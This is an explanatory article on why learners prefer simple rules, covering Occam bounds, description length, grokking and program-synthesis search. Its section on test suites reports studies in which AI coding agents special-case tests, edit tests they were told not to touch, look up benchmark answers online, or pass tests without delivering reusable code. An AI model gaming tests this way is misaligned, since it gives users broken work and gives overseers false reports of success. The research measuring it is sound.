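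Program length and circuit size can also rank two functions in opposite orders. If all functions of 20-bit strings are listed in a fixed order, one of them is the first that no circuit of up to 20,000 gates can compute. A program of perhaps 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, could find it by trying every circuit. A second function returns 1 for 500 randomly chosen strings and 0 for the rest. It needs a longer program, because describing those strings takes about 6,200 bits, but a circuit of about 10,000 gates can compute it. Levin's measure would add several hundred thousand bits to the first program's score because its search would take so long.

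### Why should the simpler rule be the true one?

The Occam bound depends on the number of candidate programs, not their length, even though it is the best-known mathematical argument for preferring short programs. Blumer and colleagues called their 1987 paper "Occam's Razor", after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* applies the bound to a deliberately odd learner, which numbers all programs and, given *n* examples, considers only those whose number is a prime up to *n*. With 100 random examples, it has 25 candidates. The probability that at least one candidate with an error of 10% or more fits all the examples is at most 25 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07%. As *n* grows, most of the candidates are very long programs, but the guarantee keeps improving.

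The rules f₁ and f₂ illustrate the same point. The first, f₁, is one of the 361 functions of the form ax + b modulo 19, and f₂ is one of the 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b modulo 19. Ebtekar and colleagues note that learning theory gives a reason to choose a small set of candidates, but no reason to prefer the first set to the second. Someone could have chosen either set before seeing the data, so if the second seems tailored to the examples, that is because people already favour straight lines.

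Herrmann (2020) turns this into an objection in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem for a learner that considers only the most complex hypotheses, and argues that if the original theorem supports Occam's razor, this one supports the opposite. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that this "Anti-Occam" learner is not well defined, because programs have no maximum length and so there may be no most complex hypotheses to start from.

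Keinath-Esmail and Louis also identify a practical advantage of trying programs in order of length. The learner is certain to reach the intended rule eventually, and the list of candidates stays fairly small. A learner with an arbitrary list of the same size might never reach it. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that none of this makes a simple rule more likely to be true, and quote Judea Pearl's 1978 statement that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

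*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a more limited version of the principle. It treats simplicity as a property of a whole class of hypotheses rather than of any single hypothesis, and the justification is relative to the class the learner has chosen. The Occam bound fits this account because it also concerns a whole list of candidates.

A weak preference for short programs follows from probability alone. The probabilities of the infinitely many programs can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1,000 programs can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Beyond some length, every program must be less likely than that. The same argument works for any positive threshold, but it doesn't establish what that length is or how to rank the programs shorter than it, so it can't be used to choose between first bit and parity.

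A stronger preference has to be based on facts about where rules come from. Keinath-Esmail and Louis observe that data in many practical problems have a structure that makes them compressible. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that nature produces functions with simple circuits more often than others, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines. Expecting either pattern to continue still relies on induction from past cases. In programming by examples, the rules come from users. Someone who types 1993 next to "Missing page numbers, 1993" probably has in mind a rule that can be stated in a few words about years or numbers. This supports preferring rules that are short in the user's own terms, which may not have the shortest Python programs or the smallest circuits.

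## When is memorising the examples the cheapest fit?

A learner can always fit the examples by storing them in a lookup table. Whether a rule is simpler than the table depends on how many examples there are, because the table grows with every example and the rule does not. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, compares them by adding up bits. It gives a hypothesis *H* for data *D* the score

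total cost = L(H) + L(D | H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to write down whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. L(D | H) is zero for a rule that reproduces every output. A rule that gets most of the outputs right needs a list of corrections, which adds to the total.

Suppose a lookup table takes 6 bits for the instruction to look up an input, plus 12 bits for each stored example, while the intended rule takes 60 bits. With four examples the table takes 54 bits, so it is shorter than the rule. With five it takes 66, and the rule is shorter from then on. The two lengths are equal at (60 − 6)/12 = 4.5 examples. In a different language, with a built-in operation that cuts the same rule to 20 bits, they are equal at about 1.2, so the rule is shorter from two examples on.

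The preference switches abruptly from the table to the rule as examples are added. If every extra bit halves a program's weight, as in Solomonoff's prior, a program that is 6 bits shorter than another has 64 times its weight. The table therefore has 64 times the weight of the 60-bit rule with four examples, but only 1/64 of its weight with five. Even when the table is shorter, a learner still needs a rule to give an answer for a new input. Some program-search languages avoid the problem because they cannot express a table.

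The six examples on four-bit strings are far too few for any Python program to be shorter than a list of the outputs. Given the inputs, listing the six outputs takes 6 bits, while the four characters of `x>>3` take 32 bits at 8 bits each. Even the outputs for all sixteen strings take only 16 bits. On 20-bit strings, the first-bit program takes 40 bits, so it is shorter than the list once there are 41 examples. The parity program takes 120 bits, so it needs 121 examples. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) that a lookup table achieves no compression, because it is as long as the data it explains.

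The second part of the description length is often larger than the first. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) calculates both parts for small networks that predict the next symbol in strings such as "aaabbb", which have equal numbers of a's and b's. A network that does this perfectly takes 139 bits to write down. It leaves about 1,532 bits of the training data unexplained, because no rule can predict how many a's a random string will have. A search then started from that network and tried to reduce only the unexplained part, with a limit on network size. It found a 430-bit network that left about 1,488 bits unexplained, so the change added 291 bits to the network to save 44 bits of data. On new strings, the larger network needed 13% more bits than the best possible predictor.

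### Exceptions and constants

The shortest program that fits the examples may also be a rule with a list of exceptions. In English, for example, most verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", and speakers memorise exceptions such as "went" and "sang". In program induction, a learner can keep a shortcut rule that an example has contradicted by listing that example as an exception.

Suppose a 40-bit shortcut rule fails on the fourth and seventh examples, and each exception takes 12 bits, the same as an entry in the lookup table. The totals in bits are as follows.

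| Examples | Lookup table | Shortcut with exceptions | Intended rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 40 | 60 | table |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 60 | table |
| 3 | 42 | 40 | 60 | shortcut |
| 4 | 54 | 52 | 60 | shortcut, one exception |
| 5 | 66 | 52 | 60 | shortcut, one exception |
| 6 | 78 | 52 | 60 | shortcut, one exception |
| 7 | 90 | 64 | 60 | intended rule |

A learner that minimises total cost will return the shortcut until the shortcut has failed twice, and only then switch to the intended rule. This takes 20 random examples on average if the shortcut fails on one input in ten, and 2,000 if it fails on one in a thousand.

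Exceptions are useful when an example is wrong. If a user mistypes one output, the intended rule with one exception takes 72 bits. The table is shorter for up to five examples, and the rule with its exception is shorter for six or more. A learner that cannot list exceptions would have to reject the intended rule because of the typing error.

A formula that looks like a rule can store a lookup table in its constants. In f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19, from the previous section, the constants are the examples. Each time a new example contradicts the formula, repairing it adds another constant, which takes about 4.25 bits, so the formula grows with the data as a table does.

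A constant can also be a legitimate part of a rule. "Add the two numbers and take the remainder on division by 113" contains the number 113, which takes about 7 bits to write however many examples there are. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly defines a memorising system as one whose description grows with the amount of data rather than with the complexity of the underlying pattern.

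### Grokking and the critical dataset size

Neural networks can go from memorising to generalising during a single training run. In grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues discovered, a network fits its training data long before it generalises. In the standard task, addition modulo 113, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Researchers train the network on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and test it on the rest. In one run from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023), the network fitted every training pair by step 200 but did not generalise well until about step 6,000.

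Varma and colleagues explain the delay by supposing that the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms. The memorising circuit stores the training pairs. The generalising circuit represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, like adding hours on a clock face, so it works for every pair. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the generalising circuit in trained networks.

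Training with weight decay minimises a sum that resembles the two-part cost:

training loss + (α/2)‖θ‖².

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm and α is the strength of weight decay. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the training loss falls as the correct answer's logit rises above the others. Larger logits generally require larger weights, which increase the second term. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. Once a network has both circuits, training can reduce the sum by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

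Weight norm here corresponds to program length. The memorising circuit has to change for almost every new example, so the norm it needs to produce a given logit rises with the size of the dataset. The generalising circuit already gives the right answer for a new example, so its norm stays the same. The two circuits are equally efficient at the critical dataset size. The memorising circuit needs less norm than the generalising one on smaller datasets and more on larger ones. The strength of weight decay, α, should not affect the critical size, because it multiplies the norm penalty for both circuits.

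Varma and colleagues tested this by comparing networks trained on random answers, which a network can only memorise, with networks that had trained on large datasets and relied almost entirely on the angle method. The parameter norm needed to produce a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorising networks but stayed flat in the generalising ones. Both results varied considerably with the random starting weights, and a few memorising circuits were more efficient than the generalising ones.

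Varma and colleagues also used the theory to predict an effect nobody had reported, which they call ungrokking. A network that has learned the general method should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten runs at each of seven sizes. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, although the networks still answered the training pairs correctly. The change was sharp and came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. Many of their nine other tasks gave similar results.

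A third, less certain prediction was that a network with a training set near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and be only partly accurate on new pairs. Out of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly ended this way. Others were partly accurate only temporarily. One network trained on 1,532 pairs got about 55% of new pairs right for ten million passes through the data, then rose to 100%.

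These experiments also show that the critical size varies with a network's starting weights. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept "oversimplified" because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

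All of these sizes are far above the crossover for a Python program. The expression `(a+b)%113` has nine characters, or 72 bits, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits to list, so the rule is shorter than the list once there are eleven examples. A network of this kind needs roughly a hundred times as many, because it has to build addition and remainder from its weights, while Python has them built in.

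### What later experiments changed

Later work measures complexity more directly than the weight norm does. DeMoss and colleagues simplified a network's weights as far as they could without changing its training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result. The size of the compressed file is an upper limit on the network's complexity. In networks with suitable regularisation (a penalty that limits complexity), the file grew while the network memorised and shrank as it generalised. Without regularisation, the file stayed large and the networks never generalised. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports similar falls in its own measures of complexity, but offers them only as support for a hypothesis about how training works.

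Varma and colleagues acknowledged that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, which their theory does not explain. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is rare. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by making all its logits larger, without changing any answer. Eventually the correct answer's term in the softmax sum is so large that rounding erases the other terms. The loss then becomes exactly zero, and the network stops learning.

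Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns logits into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs then generalised with no weight decay, while their weight norm increased substantially. Grokking therefore requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. The networks of DeMoss and colleagues that never generalised without regularisation may have stopped learning for the same numerical reason.

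A rising norm alone does not contradict the idea of efficiency, which concerns how large a logit a circuit produces relative to its norm. But without weight decay, something else must favour the generalising circuit. Varma and colleagues had suggested that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, might itself favour it.

Experiments that set the norm directly suggest that it controls when a network generalises. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that networks in ordinary training generalised when their norm fell to a particular value, which varied by only 1–2% as the share of training data changed. They then trained networks with the norm held at a chosen multiple of that value, between 0.85 and 1.15. The networks generalised at every multiple, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm. By their fitted formula,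 raising the norm by a tenth of that value roughly doubles the delay. They also found that the effect changes in networks with layer normalisation, a common component that rescales internal signals and so makes the overall size of the weights matter less.

This fits the efficiency account reasonably well. A network with a fixed total norm can still reduce its loss by moving norm from the memorising circuit to one that produces larger logits for the same norm.

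The number of examples also has a large effect on when a network generalises. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) tried 384 combinations of network width, data, learning rate and weight decay on modular addition and division. Among the runs that generalised, doubling the training data made networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling the width made them generalise only about 1.2 times sooner. In a sample of 14 runs, the weight norm when the network generalised was typically 42% of its value when the network had just finished memorising.

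Almost every run with weight decay of 1.0 or more generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that weak decay leaves the memorising solution stable however long training lasts. But no run lasted more than 150,000 steps, so the networks that didn't generalise may just have been slow. Varma and colleagues would expect weak decay to slow the switch from memorising to generalising without moving the critical training-set size. Kataria's smallest training sets for addition had about 3,800 pairs, well above the range in which Varma and colleagues saw the two circuits balance.

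Time limits also affect estimates of the critical size. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) put the critical size at about 25% of all pairs and describe generalisation below that as impossible. Their networks trained on 20% of the pairs (about 2,300) for addition modulo 107 had not generalised after 30,000 iterations. But the network that Varma and colleagues trained on 1,532 pairs, or 12%, for modulus 113 reached 100% test accuracy after about 18 million passes. The 25% threshold must partly reflect how long researchers are willing to train, although the two sets of networks also differed in other ways.

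Singh and colleagues then made their networks generalise with 20% of the pairs by giving them more information about each pair. They trained a student network to match both the correct answers and the probabilities that a teacher network, which had already learned addition modulo 113, assigned to the possible answers. The student generalised quickly, even without weight decay, and its norm rose. The critical number of examples therefore depends on how much information each example provides.

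### Cheaper at the end or found first

The solution with the smaller norm is not always the one training finds first. Varma and colleagues showed this in a small simulation with two fixed sets of answers, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. Training could adjust only how strongly the network used each set. When the general answers had half the norm of the memorised ones but started weaker, the simulation showed grokking. When the general answers had twice the norm, the network never generalised. When the general answers had the smaller norm and both sets started equally strong, it generalised without a delay.

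So if someone stops training at step 1,000 of a run that would generalise at step 6,000, they get a network that has memorised its data, even though a simpler solution exists. But a network may never go through a memorising stage, even if it has room to store every example.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long networks of different sizes took to memorise random answers and how long they took to generalise on a real modular division task with the same number of training pairs. Their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so storing the answers to half of the pairs for modulus 113 takes about 55,000 parameters. Some networks with more than enough capacity to memorise generalised with no delay, so grokking does not always begin as soon as a network is large enough to memorise.

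This is because small networks memorise slowly. According to Song and Ye's fitted formula, memorising takes about 3,100 passes through the data when the answers fill half of a network's capacity, and about 37 when they fill a tenth. Generalising also gets faster as networks grow, but by less. A small network therefore learns the general method before it finishes memorising, while a larger one memorises first and generalises later, which is called grokking.

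The size at which the two speeds matched rose and fell with the size at which grokking began, but consistently differed from it somewhat. Song and Ye also extrapolated their formulas to larger moduli and predicted that no network size would grok in every run above a modulus of about 168. None of the sizes they tested at 197 and 199 did. Their measure of generalising time is slightly imprecise because a network may also memorise some of the pairs while it learns to divide.

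Prieto and colleagues removed the delay in another way, by making the examples harder to memorise. The usual network for modular addition has a separate input unit for each number. They instead gave each number a random 14-bit code, so different numbers shared input units. The rule and the examples were the same as before, but accuracy on the training pairs and on new pairs now rose together.

### Test suites as examples

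Programmers often check code with tests that pair an input with its expected output. If the writer of the code can see these tests, they serve as a set of examples, and the code can pass by checking for the tested inputs and returning the expected outputs. Programmers call this hard-coding or special-casing the tests. It amounts to a lookup table, or a rule with listed exceptions.

To measure how often AI coding agents memorise the examples, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives them tests that contradict the written instructions. In one illustration, the agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. Any program that passes must break the instructions, for instance with a line that returns "false" when the input is 7. The prompt tells the agents to follow the instructions when the two conflict,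 so the ideal pass rate is zero.

Zhong and colleagues changed one expected output in tests for bugs in real software projects, and GPT-5 passed the altered tests 76% of the time. It passed only 2.9% of the time on short programming-contest problems with the same kind of change. They also tried tests that contradict each other, such as requiring the same input to give both 4 and 5. No ordinary function can pass these, but a program can if it counts how often it has run or changes what "equals" means. On the software projects, GPT-5 passed 54% of these, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%.

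Special-casing was only one of the ways the models passed. OpenAI's models used it in most of their passes when a single expected output was wrong. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the prompt had forbidden. The pass rates are therefore higher than the rates of special-casing. They also come from tasks with no honest way to pass, so they don't measure how often agents special-case tests that they could pass properly.

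The instructions made a large difference. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. For o3, the pass rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told the models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so special-casing was arguably one way to obey it. On the software projects, giving GPT-5 the option to flag a task for a human reduced its pass rate from 54% to 9%, but this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

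AI companies report similar measurements in system cards, which describe their tests of new models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's rate of cheating on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates cover any way of faking success, and the problems differ from those of Zhong and colleagues, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. Such figures can also need correcting, as when Anthropic (2025) revised the impossible-task results in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 several months after releasing it.

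An agent with internet access may not need to write its own table of answers. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an evaluation in which the company Scale AI caught models searching the web for answers to the benchmark questions. Blocking a site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered their performance by about 15%. Ebtekar and colleagues measure a program's length relative to what the learner can look up. By that measure, a stored copy of the answers adds very little length if someone has already published it.

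Hiding the tests removes this option. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, cheating on the software projects fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had less information about what the code should do. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored their performance on ordinary tasks, but they could still special-case the tests.

Another approach is to show agents some of the examples and score them on others. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) did this with agents that repeatedly revised an algorithm for Quran recitation data to reduce its error. The best run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced the error on visible examples to 0.0075, while the best Claude run reached 0.0441. On held-out examples, Codex lost this large advantage, with an error of 0.0869 to Claude's 0.0796. A second Codex run's error rose from 0.0451 on visible examples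 to 0.5882 on held-out ones, mostly because its algorithm misjudged when to give no answer. There were only five runs, and the agents knew that memorising the visible examples would not help on the rest.

Agents can also pass tests without memorising anything and still not deliver what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, which is code that other programs can reuse. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour on a demonstration page. The agents could not read the tests, but in twelve of the eighteen runs they could execute them and see the names of those that failed.

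In the six runs without this access, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve, one agent never ran the tests and scored 161, while the other eleven scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven, at least one of the table's four main features worked only because the agent had built it into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was missing or unused. One agent had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

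Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code. The same change broke 12 of the 29 in a Claude run whose page used its library. The agents could not have hard-coded expected outputs that they never saw, and a table covering 222 tests would have been long anyway. They wrote code that behaved correctly but put it where no other program could reuse it, and the tests did not check for reusability.

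## Which program does classical search return?

Classical program search looks through the programs of a domain-specific language until it finds one that fits the examples. Kudasov notes that such systems typically return the first program they find, and the user adds examples if that program is wrong. The simplest method tries programs from smallest to largest, so it returns one of the smallest that fit.

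On the six examples from four-bit strings, the program that the search returns depends on the language, as it did with Python and Verilog. Suppose the language has one operation for parity and another, bit(x, i), that reads a single position. Then parity(x) has two symbols and bit(x, 1) has three, so the search returns parity. Now suppose the programs are formulas made from the variables x₁ to x₄ and ⊕ ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The first bit is x₁, with one symbol, and parity is x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄, with seven, so the same search returns the first bit.

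### Building large programs from small ones

Most enumerators work from the bottom up. They store the variables and constants in a bank, combine them into slightly larger programs, add those to the bank and repeat. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) points out that this saves work because the search never recomputes stored parts. But the number of programs still grows very quickly. In that paper's main example, removing angle brackets from text, a plain bottom-up search had not found the shortest solution after 20 minutes.

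Many systems therefore replace size with a cost that reflects how likely a program is to be useful. In *Eco Search*, Matricon, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2024) give the example of a small language in which each construct has a cost, and a program's cost is the sum of its constructs' costs. A three-symbol program that joins "Hello" to "Hello" costs 7.5, while a two-symbol program that turns the number 1 into text costs 7.7, so the search tries the longer program first. If each construct's cost is the negative logarithm of its probability, a search in order of increasing cost tries the most probable programs first. In their experiments, a neural network trained on artificial tasks supplies the probabilities.

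Changing the weights of symbols can make the search return the first bit instead of parity, even if the language stays the same. If the parity operation has weight 6, bit has weight 2, and x and 1 have weight 1 each, then parity(x) has a total weight of 7 and bit(x, 1) has a total weight of 4. The search returns bit(x, 1) because its total is lower, although parity(x) has fewer symbols.

### Merging programs that give the same outputs

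Bottom-up searches save much more time by discarding any new program that gives the same outputs on the examples as one already in the bank. Researchers call such programs observationally equivalent. Often they are the same function, as when one program returns its input and another joins an empty string to it. But the search compares them only on the example inputs, so they may differ on others.

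In an example from MIT CSAIL's *Lecture 3*, both example inputs are lists that begin with 0, so taking the first item of the input gives the same result as taking the first item of the fixed list [0]. The search keeps only one of these expressions. If it keeps the one that uses the fixed list, every larger program that should use the first item of the input will use 0 instead, and will fail on a list that begins with 7.

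Matricon and colleagues prove that if any program fits the examples, a search that merges equivalent programs will still find one that fits and has no higher cost. A larger program's outputs on the examples depend only on what its parts output there, so replacing a part with an equivalent one does not change them. The proof does not cover other inputs, where the replacement may behave differently.

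In the four-bit case, merging prevents the search from ever building parity, even if it continues after finding x₁. On all six examples, x₂ ⊕ x₃ equals x₄, so the search discards x₂ ⊕ x₃ as a duplicate. Every other way of building parity also contains a part that duplicates a smaller expression.

Suppose the user then adds the example 0100→1, which rules out x₁. A search that reused its old bank would find nothing, because it had merged every formula that fitted the six examples into x₁. It has to start again with all seven examples. On 0100, x₂ ⊕ x₃ gives 1 and x₄ gives 0, so the search now keeps both formulas.

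When equivalent programs have the same size, the search keeps the one it generates first. *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time* (Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues, 2019) notes that "extract the first number" and "extract the last number" have identical structures in Flash Fill's language and differ only in whether one index is 1 or −1. Both extract 1993 from the single example "Missing page numbers, 1993", so an enumerator that merges equivalent programs and tries 1 before −1 would return the shortcut rule, "extract the first number".

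Some systems merge even more aggressively. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) describes a search for formulas that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision. The search compares formulas on only a subset of the images, because running each one on the full dataset would take too long. According to the paper, this may remove formulas the search needs later, but it slows the exponential growth in candidates.

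### Searching at random

Stochastic search changes a program at random and counts how many examples the new version fits. It always keeps an improvement and sometimes keeps a worse version, which helps it move on from programs that no single change would improve. In the simplest version, with no penalty for length, a long enough run spends equal time on every fitting program up to a size limit. It therefore favours functions that many programs compute.

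We can calculate exactly how many ⊕ formulas fit the six examples. Each one computes either the first bit or parity. In the table, formulas count as different if their variables are in a different order or their brackets are in different places.

| Largest formula allowed | Formulas for first bit | Formulas for parity | Chance of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 symbols | 21 | 120 | 85% |
| 9 symbols | 1,925 | 120 | 6% |
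| 11 symbols | 1,925 | 20,280 | 91% |

Enumeration returns the first bit, x₁, in all three cases. The random sampler usually returns parity at the first limit, x₁ at the second and parity again at the third. This alternation is specific to ⊕, because a formula for x₁ needs an odd number of variables and a formula for parity needs an even number. But in any language, which function the sampler returns depends on how many roundabout ways there are to write each one.

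### Keeping every program and ranking them

Flash Fill finds all the programs in its language that fit the examples, then chooses among them. There may be more than 10²⁰, so it stores them in a compact form called a version-space algebra, in which programs share parts.

Singh and Gulwani describe two kinds of sharing. The first is for substrings. The system stores start and end positions separately, so 1,000 descriptions of each take up 2,000 entries instead of a million pairs. The second is for text made by joining pieces. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to split it, but only 45 different pieces. The system builds a graph with an arrow for each piece and labels the arrow with every expression that produces that piece. Each path through the graph, with one expression chosen per arrow, is a program. When the user gives a second example, the system intersects the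 two graphs to find the programs that fit both examples.

The graph contains both good and bad programs, so the result depends on a ranking function. The function has to score each part of a program separately and combine the scores, so that the system can find the highest-scoring path without listing every program.

Flash Fill's designers based its original ranking on Occam's razor, favouring programs that join fewer pieces, use simpler character classes and locate text by patterns rather than by fixed positions. Singh and Gulwani explain why rules like these conflict. The system should copy the single letter "M" from the input when turning "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", but it should not copy the "r" in "Mr." from the input when turning "Roger" into "Mr. Roger". Useful clues include whether the letter is a capital and whether the text around it is fixed, but no single clue is enough.

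They therefore learned the weights of such clues from spreadsheet tasks with several examples each. For each example, they labelled a program correct if it also fitted the task's other examples. They then adjusted the weights so that at least one correct program ranked above all the incorrect ones. The system doesn't need to rank every correct program highly, because any one of them will complete the column.

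In one test on 123 tasks not used in training, the learned ranking found the desired program from a single example on 91 tasks, and the hand-built ranking on none. With at most two examples, the learned ranking succeeded on 110 tasks and the hand-built ranking on 18. The learned ranking needed 1.49 examples on average and the hand-built one 4.17. The 4.17 figure is probably too low, because the hand-built ranking failed on 72 of the tasks and no task had more than five examples. The learned ranking added about 20 milliseconds per task.

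Gulwani and Jain compared three ways of choosing a program: by a learned ranking, by fewest operators, and at random. They used about 300 test tasks, fewer than the 640 mentioned earlier. The table gives the share of tasks on which each method's top-ranked program was correct.

| Examples | Fewest operators | Random choice | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 14.2% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 53.7% | 91.4% |
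| 3 | 88.0% | 77.0% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 94.4% | 86.6% | 98.6% |

With one example, the shortest program was right less often than a random one, probably because a fixed string takes only one operator, so the program that always writes "1993" is among the shortest. A second example with a different output rules out such programs, and the shortest program is then right much more often than a random one. Gulwani and Jain recommend favouring programs that are small and have few constants, which deals with this case.

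Natarajan and colleagues give an example where both preferences fail. A user turns "[CCC-0001" into "[CCC-0001]". The shortest program adds a closing bracket to every input, so it would add a second one to an entry such as "[CCC-002]". They report that an expert often needs one to two years to tune a ranking by hand to avoid such failures. Their learned ranking found a desired program from one example on about 67% of tasks, compared with at most 44% for the baselines. It was also competitive with the ranking in Microsoft's products, which had taken two expert-years to tune.

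A ranking can also use the remaining inputs in the user's column, which have no outputs yet. In the bibliography example, "last number" gives a column of likely years, while "first number" gives a mixture of years and page numbers. Gulwani and Jain note that the more uniform outputs are a reason to choose "last number".

### Learning a library

Library learning changes the language, whereas a ranking reorders programs within a fixed language. The best-known system is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020. It repeatedly searches for programs that solve a collection of tasks, then adds the most useful fragments that the solutions share to its library as new operations. It also trains a neural network on solved tasks and on problems it generates from its library, to predict which operations a task will need.

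DreamCoder adds a fragment to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Suppose a language has bit(x, i) and ⊕ but no parity operation. Parity then takes 15 symbols, because it needs four bit expressions of three symbols each and three ⊕ signs. Defining it as a new operation takes 16 symbols, including one for the name, and each use takes two more. The definition would increase the total from 15 symbols to 18 if one task needed parity, but reduce it from 30 to 20 if two tasks did.

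After this change, parity(x) is shorter than bit(x, 1), so a search on the six examples returns parity instead of the first bit, which it returned before the system learned its library. The change makes sense if future users will want parity as often as past users did. Taking any vocabulary from earlier tasks relies on the same kind of assumption.

### Adding examples until a checker is satisfied

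Sometimes the user can state exactly what a correct program must do without knowing how to write it. Counterexample-guided synthesis uses such a specification to generate its own examples. A learner proposes a program that fits the examples so far. A checker then either proves that the program meets the specification or returns an input on which it fails. The learner adds this counterexample to the examples and tries again. If the process finishes, the program is correct on every input, so the learner's preferences mostly affect how long the search takes.

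Suppose the specification is parity and the learner proposes x₁. The checker returns 0001, whose output should be 1. If ⊕ is the only operation, parity is the only rule left. But if the language also has "or" (∨), the formula x₁ ∨ ((x₂ ∨ x₃) ⊕ x₄) fits all seven examples and has seven symbols, the same as parity. If the learner proposes this formula before parity, the checker must return another counterexample, such as 1001, where the formula gives 1 and parity gives 0.

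In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in five leading tools. They gave each tool 180 tasks, 30 minutes per task, and six grammars of increasing richness, from simple equalities to arbitrary integer arithmetic. Each task was to find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time a program repeats a loop and is strong enough to prove the program correct. As the grammar grew, every tool failed on more of the tasks it could solve with a simpler one. Allowing multiplication by constants, for instance, made CVC4 fail on 21 tasks it had solved with simpler grammars.

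On one task, the tool LoopInvGen took 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with a grammar of simple inequalities, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the richest grammar. A grammar of intermediate richness produced the same invariant as the richest one in 57 rounds. In the additional rounds, LoopInvGen tried complicated formulas that fitted the counterexamples so far but were not part of any correct answer.

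Overfitting explains only some of the slowdowns. Padhi and colleagues compared pairs of successful LoopInvGen runs on the same task with different grammars, and the richer grammar was slower in 65% of them. The number of rounds rose in 27% of these slower runs, stayed the same in 67% and fell in 6%. When the number of rounds stayed the same, the tool was slower mainly because it had more formulas to search. They did not measure rounds in the other four tools.

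They also prove that no learner can avoid the problem with a rich enough grammar. A deterministic learner makes one proposal for each possible series of counterexamples. For functions of four bits, there are

1 + 16·2 + 16·15·2² + 16·15·14·2³ = 27,873

series of up to three counterexamples, so a learner can reach at most 27,873 functions after three. A grammar that expresses all 65,536 functions must include some that need a fourth, even if the checker always picks the most helpful counterexample. A different learner could find any one of those functions immediately by proposing it first.

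Their remedy is to try several grammars. One version, PLearn, runs copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar, and returns the answer from the first to succeed. All five tools failed less often with PLearn, and richer grammars tended to reduce failures instead of adding to them. But running many copies takes a lot of computation, so Padhi and colleagues also developed hybrid enumeration, in which a single search moves between the grammars. For each pairing of a grammar and a formula size, it raises the number of variables, constants and operations in the grammar to the power of the size, and it tries the pairings with the smallest results first.

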